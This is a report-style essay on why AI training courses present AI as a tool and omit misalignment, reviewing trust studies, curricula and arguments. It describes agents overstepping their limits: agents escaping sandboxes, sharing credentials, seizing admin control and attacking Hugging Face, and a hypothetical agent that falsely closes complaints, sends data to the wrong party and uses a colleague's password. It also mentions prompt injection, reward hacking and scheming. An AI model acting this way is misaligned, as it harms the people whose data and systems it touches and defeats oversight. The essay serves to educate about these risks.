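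| Story | Closest origin of harm | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| User chooses the goal and the method | Misuse | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| User chooses the goal, AI chooses the method | Misalignment | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| AI chooses both | Misalignment | 49.4 | 73.2 |

People with no special training therefore distinguished misuse from misalignment once they knew what had happened. When a further experiment added the developer to the story, participants considered the developer an important cause and the user less of one, but they did not see the AI as any less of a cause.

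These judgements fit poorly with the Commerce Department's rule that "the person using it is responsible for its outcomes". An employer may have good reasons for the rule, but staff might find it unfair if an agent broke the law to complete an innocent request. Readers of the stories also knew things that a real user may not. An official who sees only the money arrive can't tell which of the three stories is true.

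### Which words make people trust AI?

Labels can affect trust as well as blame. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) tested different terms for the same decision-making system. Calling it a "statistical model" raised ratings of trust and fairness compared with the baseline term. The effect of "algorithm" depended on the task, and its advantage in trust disappeared when the system assigned work. The results did not include the term "tool".

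The first study in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe et al., 2020) likewise did not include "tool" among its descriptions of the AI. It introduced a travel chatbot as a "trained professional travel assistant", a "shrewd travel executive", an "inexperienced teenager" or a "toddler", to vary how warm and competent it seemed.

A tool is one of the most common things Americans compare AI to. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like" and collected nearly 12,000 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. About 10% compared AI to a tool such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife, slightly more than compared it to a brain (also about 10%) or a search engine (9%). Comparisons to friends, teachers and assistants became more common over the period.

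People whose metaphors made AI sound warm or competent trusted it more and were more willing to use it. Trust was higher among people who compared AI to a god or a brain, and lower among those who compared it to a thief. But the type of metaphor explained only 3% of the variation in trust beyond what age, sex, ethnicity, date and use of AI explained. Cheng and colleagues think "tool" may be more accurate than "genie" or "god", and worry that warm, humanlike descriptions encourage too much trust. They caution that their data can't show whether metaphors change behaviour, since people who already trust AI may choose friendlier metaphors.

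None of the common metaphors captures goal misgeneralization well. One participant's comparison to teaching a dog tricks by rewarding good behaviour may come closest, since it at least raises the question of what the dog has actually learned from the rewards. Only 2% of participants compared AI to an animal of any kind.

### Does a warning change what people do?

Telling people that AI is not neutral can change how they use it. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) asked 149 Indians and Americans to write short personal texts with an AI that suggested words. Some first saw a bar chart of the AI's supposed views on subjects such as religion and security. Seeing the chart reduced the share of the final text that came from the AI by an average of 20%. Most suggestions were neutral with respect to the values in the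 chart, so the chart itself probably caused the change.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a lesson based on the values criticism. It doesn't test the goals criticism, and writing more of an essay oneself is different from noticing that an agent has tampered with a file.

A general warning that AI makes mistakes may not stop people from trusting it too much. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two experiments in which people made simulated life-or-death decisions with advice from a robot. The robot introduced itself as fallible, and its advice was random, but participants still frequently changed their minds when it disagreed with them. They trusted it modestly more when its social behaviour was humanlike, which is one reason to describe AI in plainer, more tool-like terms.

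But people can also trust an obvious tool too much. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes two incidents in which military operators, who had the final decision on whether to fire, trusted incorrect signals from automated radar systems. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question" among crews of the Patriot air-defence system. A missile battery is at least as clearly a weapon as a rifle, but thinking of it as a weapon did not make its operators sceptical.

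Good performance can make the problem worse. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users said they checked AI agents less after the agents had repeatedly succeeded. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Like Alice with her scheduling assistant, such users would have difficulty noticing goal misgeneralization.

According to *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), most research on trust is also limited to systems that inform or recommend, not ones that act. People have to judge whether advice is correct, but with an agent they must also judge whether it should have sent an email or changed a file at all. None of the tool-or-agent experiments above measured how much access people would give an agent or how closely they would watch it, so the framing's effect on delegation remains unknown.

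### Do warnings about catastrophe crowd out other risks?

An instructor might leave out misalignment for fear that dramatic stories will distract students from bias and privacy. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a similar worry in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, while a control group read none.

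In the first and third experiments, existential-risk headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, ratings of how serious immediate harms would be fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the drop was of borderline significance after correction for multiple tests and did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

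This is good evidence against the idea that individuals have a fixed amount of worry to divide among risks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it is weaker evidence about institutions, because funding and regulators' attention could still shift. Teaching time is also limited, so 15 minutes on misalignment in a one-hour course has to replace something else. But teachers have little reason to fear that students who hear about misaligned agents will stop caring about biased ones.

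### Cadets, officers and deference

Some of the most relevant experiments involve military learners. Kahn and colleagues had 236 West Point cadets identify a target, receive advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and then decide whether to change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public in nine countries, similar to the cadets in age and education. The cadets were less likely than the comparison group to follow the algorithm too readily or reject it too quickly.

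Both mistakes can cause deaths. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner even though their combat system had correctly identified it as civilian.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the cadets' better judgement, but acknowledge they can't prove it. Cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point, and the academy selects them carefully. Fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. The result also can't show whether the tool framing helps, because West Point teaches "human–machine teaming" along with much else about technology and decisions.

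In the earlier public experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), people with the least trust in AI were the most prone to reject its advice, and information about the algorithm's confidence affected them less. A course that only frightened its students might therefore replace too much reliance on AI with too little.

Surveys of officers have varied the technology rather than how it is described. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports an experiment on service members' willingness to work with AI-enhanced weapons in a hypothetical war against a major power. The experiment varied nine attributes, including how the military used the weapons and who oversaw them. Overall, service members doubted the merits of teaming with machines, and their trust depended on technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight. These are sensible criteria, but a weapon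 with a misgeneralized goal could seem excellent in both its specifications and its effectiveness.

Anecdotes from instructors describe less cautious behaviour in the classroom. Matthew Woessner taught at the Army War College, whose students are mostly senior officers. In *A Guide to Collaborating With AI in the Military Classroom* (Woessner, 2025), he recalls that students readily challenged their classmates but showed "a strange type of deference" to AI on controversial questions. He attributes this to how authoritative and balanced the chatbot sounds, and recommends having students dissect its arguments whenever they use it.

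In *Change or Just Cheating?* (2026), Devine and Graham, an instructor and a recent graduate of Army courses, report that officers increasingly leave essays and even theses to AI. They concede that empirical evidence is limited because such cheating is hard to prove. They also mention that students defer to AI, but they take that observation from Woessner, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The anecdotes and the surveys don't necessarily conflict. An officer may distrust an autonomous weapon in a hypothetical war and still accept a chatbot's summary the night before a seminar. Officers' stated trust in AI may therefore be a poor guide to how carefully they will check its output.

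### What a direct test would look like

A direct test of the framing would randomly assign trainees to one of four versions of the same module. Each version would describe AI as either a tool or an agent, and would either include or omit a short explanation of how a system can learn the wrong goal. Comparing just a "tool" version with an "agent" version would not separate the effect of the framing from the effect of teaching about misalignment, because the agent version would probably also contain more about misalignment.

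Afterwards, trainees could decide what access to give an agent and review an activity log that contains an unauthorized change, as in the question suggested for InnovateUS's surveys. If 30% of one group noticed the change and 40% of another did, researchers would need about 360 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Four groups would require about 1,440 trainees, a small fraction of the number who already take government AI courses. Researchers could repeat the test a few months later to see whether any benefit lasted after a long run of good work by the agent.

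## Why do courses present AI as a tool, and are the reasons good?

Course designers rarely explain in writing why they call AI a tool. Other people have defended the description, and their arguments support much of what the courses teach, such as holding a person responsible for the result and covering leaks and invented facts first. But none of these arguments justifies leaving out misalignment. The omission may be due more to practical pressures, such as adoption targets and short courses, though most of the evidence for that is circumstantial.

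### Somebody has to be responsible

If a government AI agent sends a citizen's medical records to the wrong address, officials should not be able to blame the software. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to the agents that hacked Hugging Face. It argues that a model's outputs result from human decisions, and that investigators who start with the model's behaviour instead of management's choices risk "building the company's defense for it".

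That is a fair warning about anyone who uses "rogue" as an excuse. But we can hold people responsible without claiming that the system has no aims. Dog owners may have to pay for bites, and employers are often liable for what their employees do at work, even though dogs and employees have aims.

California has taken the same approach to AI. Its Civil Code section 1714.46 stops anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. Yet the law's definition of AI allows for varying levels of autonomy and for "explicit or implicit objectives", so it can cover systems with goals that nobody wrote down. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which traces the idea to a 1979 IBM maxim that computers can't be held accountable. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability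 for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's author, predicted that it would "hold up as the technology continues to evolve", which might not be true of a rule that depended on AI having no aims.

California's rule is broader than the Commerce Department's, since it covers developers as well as users. It also lets defendants present evidence about what they could have foreseen. A user who had never heard that an agent might exceed its instructions could plausibly argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Employers who want to hold staff responsible for what their agents do therefore have a reason to teach them about misalignment.

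### Software is not a mind

Calling AI a tool may also discourage people from imagining a person inside it. Sinha's *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026) argues that the usual terms for AI distort people's understanding and misdirect their concern. It finds broken metaphors in both the panic over rogue synthetic minds and utopian hype. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism, but also counts three major incidents in which agents got out of their sandboxes.

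*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) offers a more careful version of this view. Some legal scholars want the law to treat an AI agent like a human agent, such as a broker who acts for a client. Desai and Riedl reply that AI agents are "fundamentally software", so the incentives and penalties that restrain a broker are the wrong way to control them. But they still use agency law as a list of harms that engineers should prevent, such as agents exceeding their authority.

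People can therefore deny that software has a mind and still warn that it may do things nobody authorized. *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026) gives an example from 1988, when a graduate student released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It spread more than he had planned, infecting about 6,000 machines within a day, a tenth of the internet at the time. The program was following its author's instructions rather than a wrongly learned goal, but people could see that it was out of control without believing it had a mind. An instructor can explain goal misgeneralization just as plainly, without using the words "want" or "rogue".

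### Leaks and invented facts are more common

Training time is short, and most staff are far more likely to paste a secret into a chatbot or repeat something it made up than to encounter a misaligned agent. Rainie and Porumbescu made a similar case for practical training when they introduced the InnovateUS survey. Agents' work may also seem too dull to be dangerous. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quotes Christina Dance of the software company Workday, who said the Pentagon was using agents for "paperwork-type pain points" and keeping them away from the front line.

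This is a good argument for spending most of a one-hour course on leaks and false output, but not for leaving out misalignment, because the remaining harm also depends on what the usual checks miss. Suppose that in 10,000 tasks, agents make a false statement in 500 and take an unauthorized action in ten. If staff check the output and catch 95% of the false statements but none of the unauthorized actions, 25 false statements and all ten unauthorized actions get through. The checks have reduced the ratio of false statements to unauthorized actions from 50:1 to 2.5:1.

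These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable ones for real offices. But they illustrate that as a course gets better at teaching people to check output, a larger share of the remaining harm comes from what the course left out. Paperwork can also involve a lot of personal data. Pentagon officials told MeriTalk that the department had created more than 100,000 agents in recent months.

### Users cannot retrain a model

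Teaching a supply officer how a model's training goes wrong might seem pointless, because the officer can't correct a goal the model has learned.

Drivers can't redesign their brakes either, but they still learn that stopping takes longer in the rain. Users often have some control over what an agent can reach. Desai and Riedl point out that agents do much of their work through APIs, which let one program request something from another. Whoever runs the API can refuse the request. Desai and Riedl also want agents to explain an action before taking it, so that the user can correct or prevent it. Users need these controls because they can't retrain the model. They can skip the mathematics of reinforcement learning, but they need to know that a model can score well in training and still have learned the wrong goal.

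### Experts disagree about loss of control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case for treating AI as a tool. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they argue that people can keep control of even very advanced AI. They expect its effects to be as profound as those of electricity, but to arrive gradually. They also doubt that experts will ever agree about AI risk, because the two main camps start from different worldviews. A course designer might reasonably decide to stay out of that dispute.

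Narayanan and Kapoor do not deny that AI can be misaligned. They call *catastrophic* misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. They compare it to the risk from an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth, until better measurements settled the question.

They also argue that organizations would find a badly misaligned system early. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important.

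This works for a robot that misbehaves in its first tests. It doesn't work for the corridor robot that learned to walk right, which would have passed every test until somebody moved the coin. The argument also assumes that people will stop a system as soon as it misbehaves, and at OpenAI they did not. Nguyen and colleagues assembled this timeline, mostly from the company's own disclosures:

- **26 May:** An OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board and the internet in ways the rules did not allow. Nobody shut it down.
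- **27 June:** A monitoring alert led staff to an improvised message board on which about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, including credentials. Staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
- **5–7 July:** Another alert showed that agents had gained administrator-level control of the internal software they were using as a message board. OpenAI made partial repairs and resumed the work.
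- **10–13 July:** About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.
- **23 July:** OpenAI shut down the research models, 58 days after the first warning.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since revised their views. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". But in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote that control "is not a solved problem". They admitted they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test a model.

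They have not abandoned their framework. They think known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and that additional money would do more good in control than in alignment. They also see the incidents as evidence that problems become visible early, while agents are still bad at hiding what they have done. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) accepts that a sudden break, such as self-improving AI, could make the framework obsolete. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes much more of the framework, including the claims that control is enough without alignment and that society can give speculative risks a low priority.

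The two sides disagree about how bad things could get and which defences deserve the most money. Both accept that OpenAI's agents hacked another company, and both want to prevent a repeat. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) even includes alignment in its list of defences, as "only one part" of a broad portfolio. An instructor can teach what happened and how to limit it without taking a position on human extinction.

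### Could AI have stayed a tool?

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) of the charity evaluator GiveWell proposed that developers build powerful AI as a tool rather than an agent. He was criticizing a research group that hoped to make AI safe by giving it the right goals. Both kinds of program calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given the available data. A tool then shows the user that action and explains it, while an agent carries it out.

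Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to accept or ignore. He saw "no reason to expect" such a program to trick anyone. *Tools versus agents*, a response to his essay, describes a hypothetical AI that has to prevent human suffering and produces two plans, one to kill everyone and one to cure all diseases. If the AI is a tool, a person can read both plans before either is carried out.

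Some people had argued to Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that developers that reckless would also ignore research on safe goals, so the remedy was security measures to stop anyone from launching unsafe agents.

Gwern Branwen, a writer on technology, gave a fuller version of the objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. One of his reasons is that the faster AI gets, the more an employer gains by dropping human review. Suppose an AI system spends ten minutes on a benefit claim and an official spends another ten reviewing it. Even if the system became instantaneous, the office could only double its output while the official still reviewed every claim.

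Branwen also argued that agents would become more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. And he doubted that human review would keep tools safe. A summary can leave out a plan's main drawback, and people check less as they come to trust a system.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned whether highly capable AI had to be a single agent. He described it as a collection of services, such as translating, designing and programming. Some services could be agents, but in a 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said that agents "are not central, they are products". The collection would not need goals of its own.

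Drexler was right that agents are products, since companies build them from models that can also just answer questions. But agents are now so widespread that a soldier can make one with the agent designer on GenAI.mil. This fits Branwen's prediction, although pressure from leaders to use AI may explain the spread just as well as efficiency does.

Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents now depends mostly on how a system is configured. An email assistant that can only save drafts is a tool in his sense, but it becomes an agent when someone lets it send emails. His assurance about trickery holds up less well, because it assumed that programmers would write the scoring step and could inspect it. Language models learn much of their behaviour in training, and the model that learned to convince its evaluators without becoming more accurate could have misled people just by answering.

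According to this argument, a tool is safe because it leaves the action to a person. That gives no reason to think an agent that sends its own emails is safe, even if a course calls it a tool.

### Pressures on course designers

Course writers also face pressure from deadlines and managers, which could lead them to present AI as a tool even if nobody had thought about the arguments for doing so. The table separates what is documented about each pressure from what is still a guess.

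| Possible cause | What is documented | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption targets | Military leaders want staff to use AI daily and see training as a way to achieve this | Designers left out misalignment so as not to put people off |
| Short courses | The Marine Corps course lasts 45 minutes and the British introduction 15 | Designers considered the topic and cut it for lack of time |
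| Statutory topic lists | The US AI Training Act names discrimination and privacy as risks, but not misalignment | Designers treated the named risks as a complete list |
| Vendor-supplied training | Some training teaches people to use particular commercial products | Vendors influenced which risks the courses cover |
| Instructors' expertise | Six students and two faculty members designed one Army module | The designers did not know enough to include misalignment |

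The evidence is strongest for adoption targets. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) reports that the defence secretary told all staff to work GenAI.mil into their daily routines immediately, and said that mastering AI as a tool would put them ahead of adversaries. MeriTalk reports that Maj. Christopher Clark, who leads the Marine Corps' work on AI, said in July 2026 that training is "driving the adoption". He wants it to make people comfortable with the technology. A course designer with those instructions has an obvious reason to be reassuring, but no public document shows anyone removing a lesson on misalignment for that reason.

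Courses can leave out a topic simply for lack of time. An AI policy course at Aalborg University in Denmark, for example, assigns *AI as Normal Technology* but requires only Parts I and IV, about 6,500 words of an essay more than twice that length. The discussion of misalignment is in Part III. Assigning only part of a long essay is common, and the lecturer may well cover misalignment in class, but students who do only the required reading will learn that AI is normal technology without reading the essay's argument about misalignment.

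The case that vendors are responsible is the weakest of the five. A company that sells AI benefits when customers trust it, but Anthropic sells AI and published the blackmail experiments. Nobody seems to have surveyed what instructors know. Most of the AI experts in Field's survey knew almost nothing about instrumental convergence, so most people who teach introductory courses probably know no more. Interviews with course designers, or early drafts of their courses, would be much better evidence on all five causes.

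### An official and her agent

Suppose an official gives an AI agent access to her email and her office's case files. She tells it to clear a backlog of 40 complaints, reply to the people who made them, and write a report. She has taken an introductory course, so she uses an approved system, checks the report carefully before sharing it, and accepts responsibility for it.

| What goes wrong | Origin of the harm | Does checking the report catch it? | What else would help? |
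|---|---|---|---|
| She asked for full case details in a report that will go to the whole office, and it names a complainant's illness | Misuse | Yes | Nothing more needed |
| The report cites a regulation that doesn't exist | Output error | Yes | Nothing more needed |
| A complaint contains a hidden instruction, and the agent forwards her emails to an outsider | Attack | No | No permission to send |
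| The agent closes eight unanswered complaints by marking them as duplicates | Misalignment (specification gaming) | No | Comparing some closed cases with the original complaints |
| The agent sends private details to a company's lawyer instead of the person who complained | Misalignment (goal misgeneralization) | No | No permission to send, and a check of the addresses |
| The agent finds a colleague's password in an email and uses it to open a restricted file | Agentic misalignment | No | Access to fewer emails, and an action log |

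The agent sent the details to the lawyer because it had learned to reply to whoever wrote last. The developers rewarded it for replying to the complainant, but in every training case the complainant had also sent the most recent email. In this office, the last sender is sometimes the other side's lawyer. The report correctly states that the agent sent 32 replies, one for each complaint it had not closed as a duplicate.

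Narrow permissions would prevent most of this. The agent needs access only to the complaints folder, and it can save drafts without being able to send them. In Karnofsky's terms, the official would be turning her agent back into a tool. She would then have to read as many as 40 drafts, which could take 80 minutes at two minutes each. If Branwen is right, a busy office will soon want to skip this step. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent sort and summarize by itself, but to require approval for anything she can't undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

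An action log helps if the computer system writes it and the agent can't edit it. The official can search it for messages to unfamiliar addresses, deleted files, and any use of a login that isn't the agent's own, without having to read every line.

Neither rule would reveal the false duplicates, because the agent has permission to mark duplicates and the log would show eight ordinary entries. She would have to open some of the closed cases and compare them with the original complaints. If she picked five of the 40 at random, she would have about a 69% chance of including at least one of the eight, and if she picked ten, about 92%.

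She also needs a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on its cooperation, and permission to stop it before she can prove that anything is wrong. OpenAI had alerts and could stop its agents, but its staff decided in June that they didn't need to. A simple rule would be to stop the agent at the first access that nobody can explain, then investigate. The limits on sending email matter more, because stopping the agent can't bring back an email it has already sent.

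The official's IT department would probably have to set up most of this. Until it does, her employer is holding her responsible for actions she had no way of seeing.

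## Where is misalignment taught, and do students learn it?

Several universities teach how an AI system can come to pursue an unintended goal, and working professionals can study the subject in free online courses. Most of these courses attract people already interested in AI safety. Their organizers have published many figures on enrolment, satisfaction and careers, but few on what students knew before and after taking them.

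### One week in a general course

The University of Texas at Austin includes misalignment in an AI course for undergraduates in any subject. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (Xu, Procko et al., 2025) lists the course's 14 weekly topics, and the 13th is "AI Alignment and Existential Threats". The course requires no background in computing and fulfils a university ethics requirement, so it can reach people who would not choose a course on AI safety. In a typical week, students watch recorded lectures with quiz questions, discuss readings online and join a live class.

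The alignment week has no homework, and students choose the subject of their final ethics project, so they could pass without writing about misalignment. The most relevant exercise comes about five weeks earlier, in the unit on machine learning. Students photograph nearby objects to train an image classifier, test it on pictures from the internet and see its accuracy drop. They then improve it by adding more varied examples. An instructor could lead into goal misgeneralization just by asking what the classifier had learned to recognize instead of the objects.

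At the University of Washington Bothell, misalignment comes up in the first week of an introductory AI course. Pisan (2026), in *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework*, describes how he taught it to 46 students in spring 2026. They played Universal Paperclips, a browser game in which the player acts as an AI that maximizes paperclip production, and then wrote a reflection of two to three pages. The assignment asked them to connect the game to five topics:

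- instrumental convergence, and how an agent's subgoals develop
- the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal
- value alignment and specification gaming
- the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates only until it is powerful enough to stop, and the limits of human oversight
- whether an agent that perfectly carries out its objective can be evil, or whether its designers are responsible

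Players discover by playing why a paperclip maker would acquire money and computing power. But the AI in the game has exactly the goal its makers gave it, so the game illustrates a badly chosen objective, not goal misgeneralization. Pisan's students did a reinforcement learning project in the following weeks, which would be a natural place to cover goal misgeneralization.

Pisan is also unusually frank about how little a syllabus can reveal. He listed Russell and Norvig's textbook for both the 2023 and 2026 versions of the course but based neither on it. Someone who read only the syllabus might have thought that students were learning from a book that explains misalignment. He also describes ethics in the 2023 version as an ABET outcome that was "in practice nominal".

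### Courses devoted to AI safety

Harvard's first AI safety course, which Boaz Barak taught in fall 2025, was for students who could already train a neural network. According to the syllabus for *CS 2881R* (2025), one of the 13 weekly classes was on scheming, reward hacking and deception, with guest lecturers from two AI safety organizations, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. The experiment planned for that week was meant to show how impossible tasks or conflicting objectives lead a model to lie. The week's resources included the paper on the coin experiment.

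*Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, by the course's head teaching assistant, describes how students learned largely by reproducing published research. Applicants had to reproduce a result on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. Those admitted reproduced one of five suggested papers with a small change, then wrote a research paper of five to ten pages. The teaching assistant doubts that the course would have worked as well for undergraduates, because it relied on students who wanted to learn and didn't worry much about grades.

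Other universities have similar courses. UMass Amherst's *CS 690S* (2026) is a three-credit course on aligning an agent's objectives and behaviour with human values. UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* (2025) had two 80-minute classes a week and included practical work on training models. Stanford's introductory course, CS120, covers fairness and attacks as well as alignment.

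MAIA, a student group at MIT, runs a less demanding program called *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading group with no work between meetings. It has separate units on outer alignment (whether developers specified the right goal) and inner alignment (whether the system learned it). This distinction roughly matches the one between specification gaming and goal misgeneralization.

Instructors could use the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. It discusses misalignment in a chapter on the safety of individual AI systems. Another chapter covers safety engineering, which should make the book useful to engineers outside computing.

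*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used the book to test AI models. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 1,503 questions based on the book's ten chapters. Each question describes a high-stakes situation in which an AI must choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one, which usually looks useful for reaching the AI's goal. An instructor could give students the same situations and ask what might lead a system to choose the misaligned action.

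### Courses for working professionals

BlueDot Impact trains people to work on AI safety and is probably the largest provider of such training for professionals. Its *Technical AI Safety* is a free 30-hour course for engineers and researchers, who can finish it in six days or six weeks. For each unit, they read and write for two to three hours, then discuss it online for two hours with about eight others. The topics include alignment, testing models for dangerous behaviour, and controlling models that may be misaligned. Its *AGI Strategy* course takes 25 hours and is also meant for people in policy, security and operations.

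BlueDot presents *AGI Strategy* as "a launchpad for your AI safety career", and many participants want to change jobs. An engineer who likes her job and only wants to supervise her company's agents better may not want to spend 25 hours on it. She may not want to take most of the alternatives either. Those that *AI Safety Events & Training* (AISafety.com, 2026) lists for summer and autumn 2026 include eight-day bootcamps from ML4Good, with separate technical and governance tracks, and a seven-day bootcamp for security professionals.

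### Courses for officers and officials

US officials and military personnel can apply to a free programme run by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization. According to GovAI, the programme takes five hours a week for 12 weeks and covers how developers build general-purpose AI, how AI affects national security, and how governments might regulate it. The published topics don't include misalignment, though GovAI says the list is incomplete. Participants who want to put the programme on their résumé must attend at least nine sessions, write a policy memo or opinion piece, and pass an oral exam.

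In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute has trained more than 400 civil servants in what the most advanced AI systems can do, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Peter Wallich, one of the training's two developers, told GovInsider that people can manipulate AI systems into going outside their intended boundaries. It is unclear from the article whether the training also covers systems that do so without being attacked.

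Imperial College London's *AI Fundamentals* is meant to make British civil servants "expert customers" for AI in eight half-day sessions. Goal misgeneralization would fit the course well, since such customers have to know which tests to ask a supplier for.

The most technical option for officers is a master's degree in AI at the US Navy's graduate university. The Naval Postgraduate School (2025) lists 21 courses over four quarters, including "Trustworthy and Responsible AI" and "Adversarial and Secure Machine Learning". The degree's learning objectives cover enemy attacks, privacy, ethics and social implications, but not misalignment. These officers learn to train and evaluate models, so an instructor could probably explain goal misgeneralization to them in one class.

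A course with "safety" in its title may not cover misalignment. Graduate School USA's *AI Safety & Guardrails Engineering for Government Systems (Advanced) (Self-Paced)* covers filtering inputs and outputs, defending against prompt injection, red-teaming and monitoring. Monitoring might catch a misaligned agent, but the course description is mostly about attacks and output errors.

### What the results show

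BlueDot Impact has tried to measure whether its teaching changes careers. It offered places to 342 of 450 applicants in 2022, according to its *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact*. The number of them working on AI safety rose from 18 at the time to 123 about two years later.

Most of the 105 newcomers had already planned to enter the field. BlueDot credits the course with changing the careers of only 20, or about 6% of the 342. At about £440 per student, the course cost roughly £7,500 for each of those 20, though it may also have helped others find work sooner. BlueDot could have checked its estimate by tracking the applicants it narrowly rejected.

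BlueDot Impact now advertises that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months of completing a course. Without a comparison group, the figure doesn't show how many would have found such roles anyway.

#### Satisfied students

Students generally like these courses. In the official evaluation from Harvard (2025), 23 of the 35 students who gave an overall rating chose "excellent". The average was 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. At Texas, 181 students rated the importance of each part of the course, and the live class scored highest, with 4.37 out of 5. Neither survey tested whether students could explain misalignment.

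The Harvard students were also far from typical. The teaching assistant reports that 274 people filled in an interest form and 65 enrolled. In a blog post about the first class, three of the students, Chooi, Siwek and Wang, explain why they took the course, and Chooi mentions that he already helped run Harvard's AI safety student team. Students who are required to attend are unlikely to be as enthusiastic.

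One Harvard student still described AI as a tool after taking a whole course on AI safety, writing that responsibility lies "with the users of this tool" and the humans who could use AI for good or harm. This is only one comment, and the student may have considered the alternative and rejected it.

#### Knowledge and skill

BlueDot comes closest to reporting what participants learned about alignment. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, judged from interviews, exercises and projects that they picked up the techniques very well. But BlueDot didn't test participants beforehand, and they marked their own comprehension exercises. Attendance had fallen to 67% by the eighth session, so people who finished may have learned more than those who dropped out.

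The session "What is AI alignment?" got the lowest ratings for its materials, and Jones thought it was relatively weak at meeting its objectives. Some participants also did not understand why catastrophic risks mattered. If an organization that specializes in alignment finds it hard to introduce to volunteers, a general instructor will probably need several attempts.

Courses on other aspects of AI offer some guidance on how to measure learning. Participants in *We Are AI* (2025), a public course on responsible AI, rated their own understanding before and after it. In one group, the average rose from 4.08 to 6.33 out of 10, but only 12 people completed both surveys. Most participants in the course still described their understanding of algorithms as fuzzy or moderate. *The World of AI* (2025) compares first-year engineering students' answers to a pre-course survey with their marks for a final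 presentation. The presentation was a different kind of task, so a higher score doesn't show that they improved.

In *From Understanding to Creation*, Shehu (2026) analysed students' work at four stages of a George Mason University course for beginners and found that they moved from intuition to technical reasoning and designs with built-in safeguards. Their work is better evidence of what they could do than their own ratings, but Shehu was judging her own students and had no comparison group.

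#### Worry without confidence

The AI policy lectures that Weichert and colleagues tried out changed some attitudes. They surveyed 44 students before the lectures and 30 afterwards, and answers to 6 of the 14 questions changed by a statistically significant amount. On a five-point scale, average worry about the ethical impact of current AI rose from 3.66 to 4.10. Students also felt more able to discuss regulation, but their confidence in applying ethical principles or AI policies in their own work did not change significantly.

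Some of these changes may be due to chance. Weichert and colleagues compared the later answers with the earlier average as if that average were exact, which makes differences look more certain than they are. The results are also hard to reconcile, since students became more likely both to think that the government regulates AI adequately and to want extra protection.

For the assignment, all 18 groups chose to bypass a model's restrictions rather than try to align one. This kind of attack is easier and probably more fun, but it taught the students little about why training can go wrong.

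### Objections to teaching misalignment

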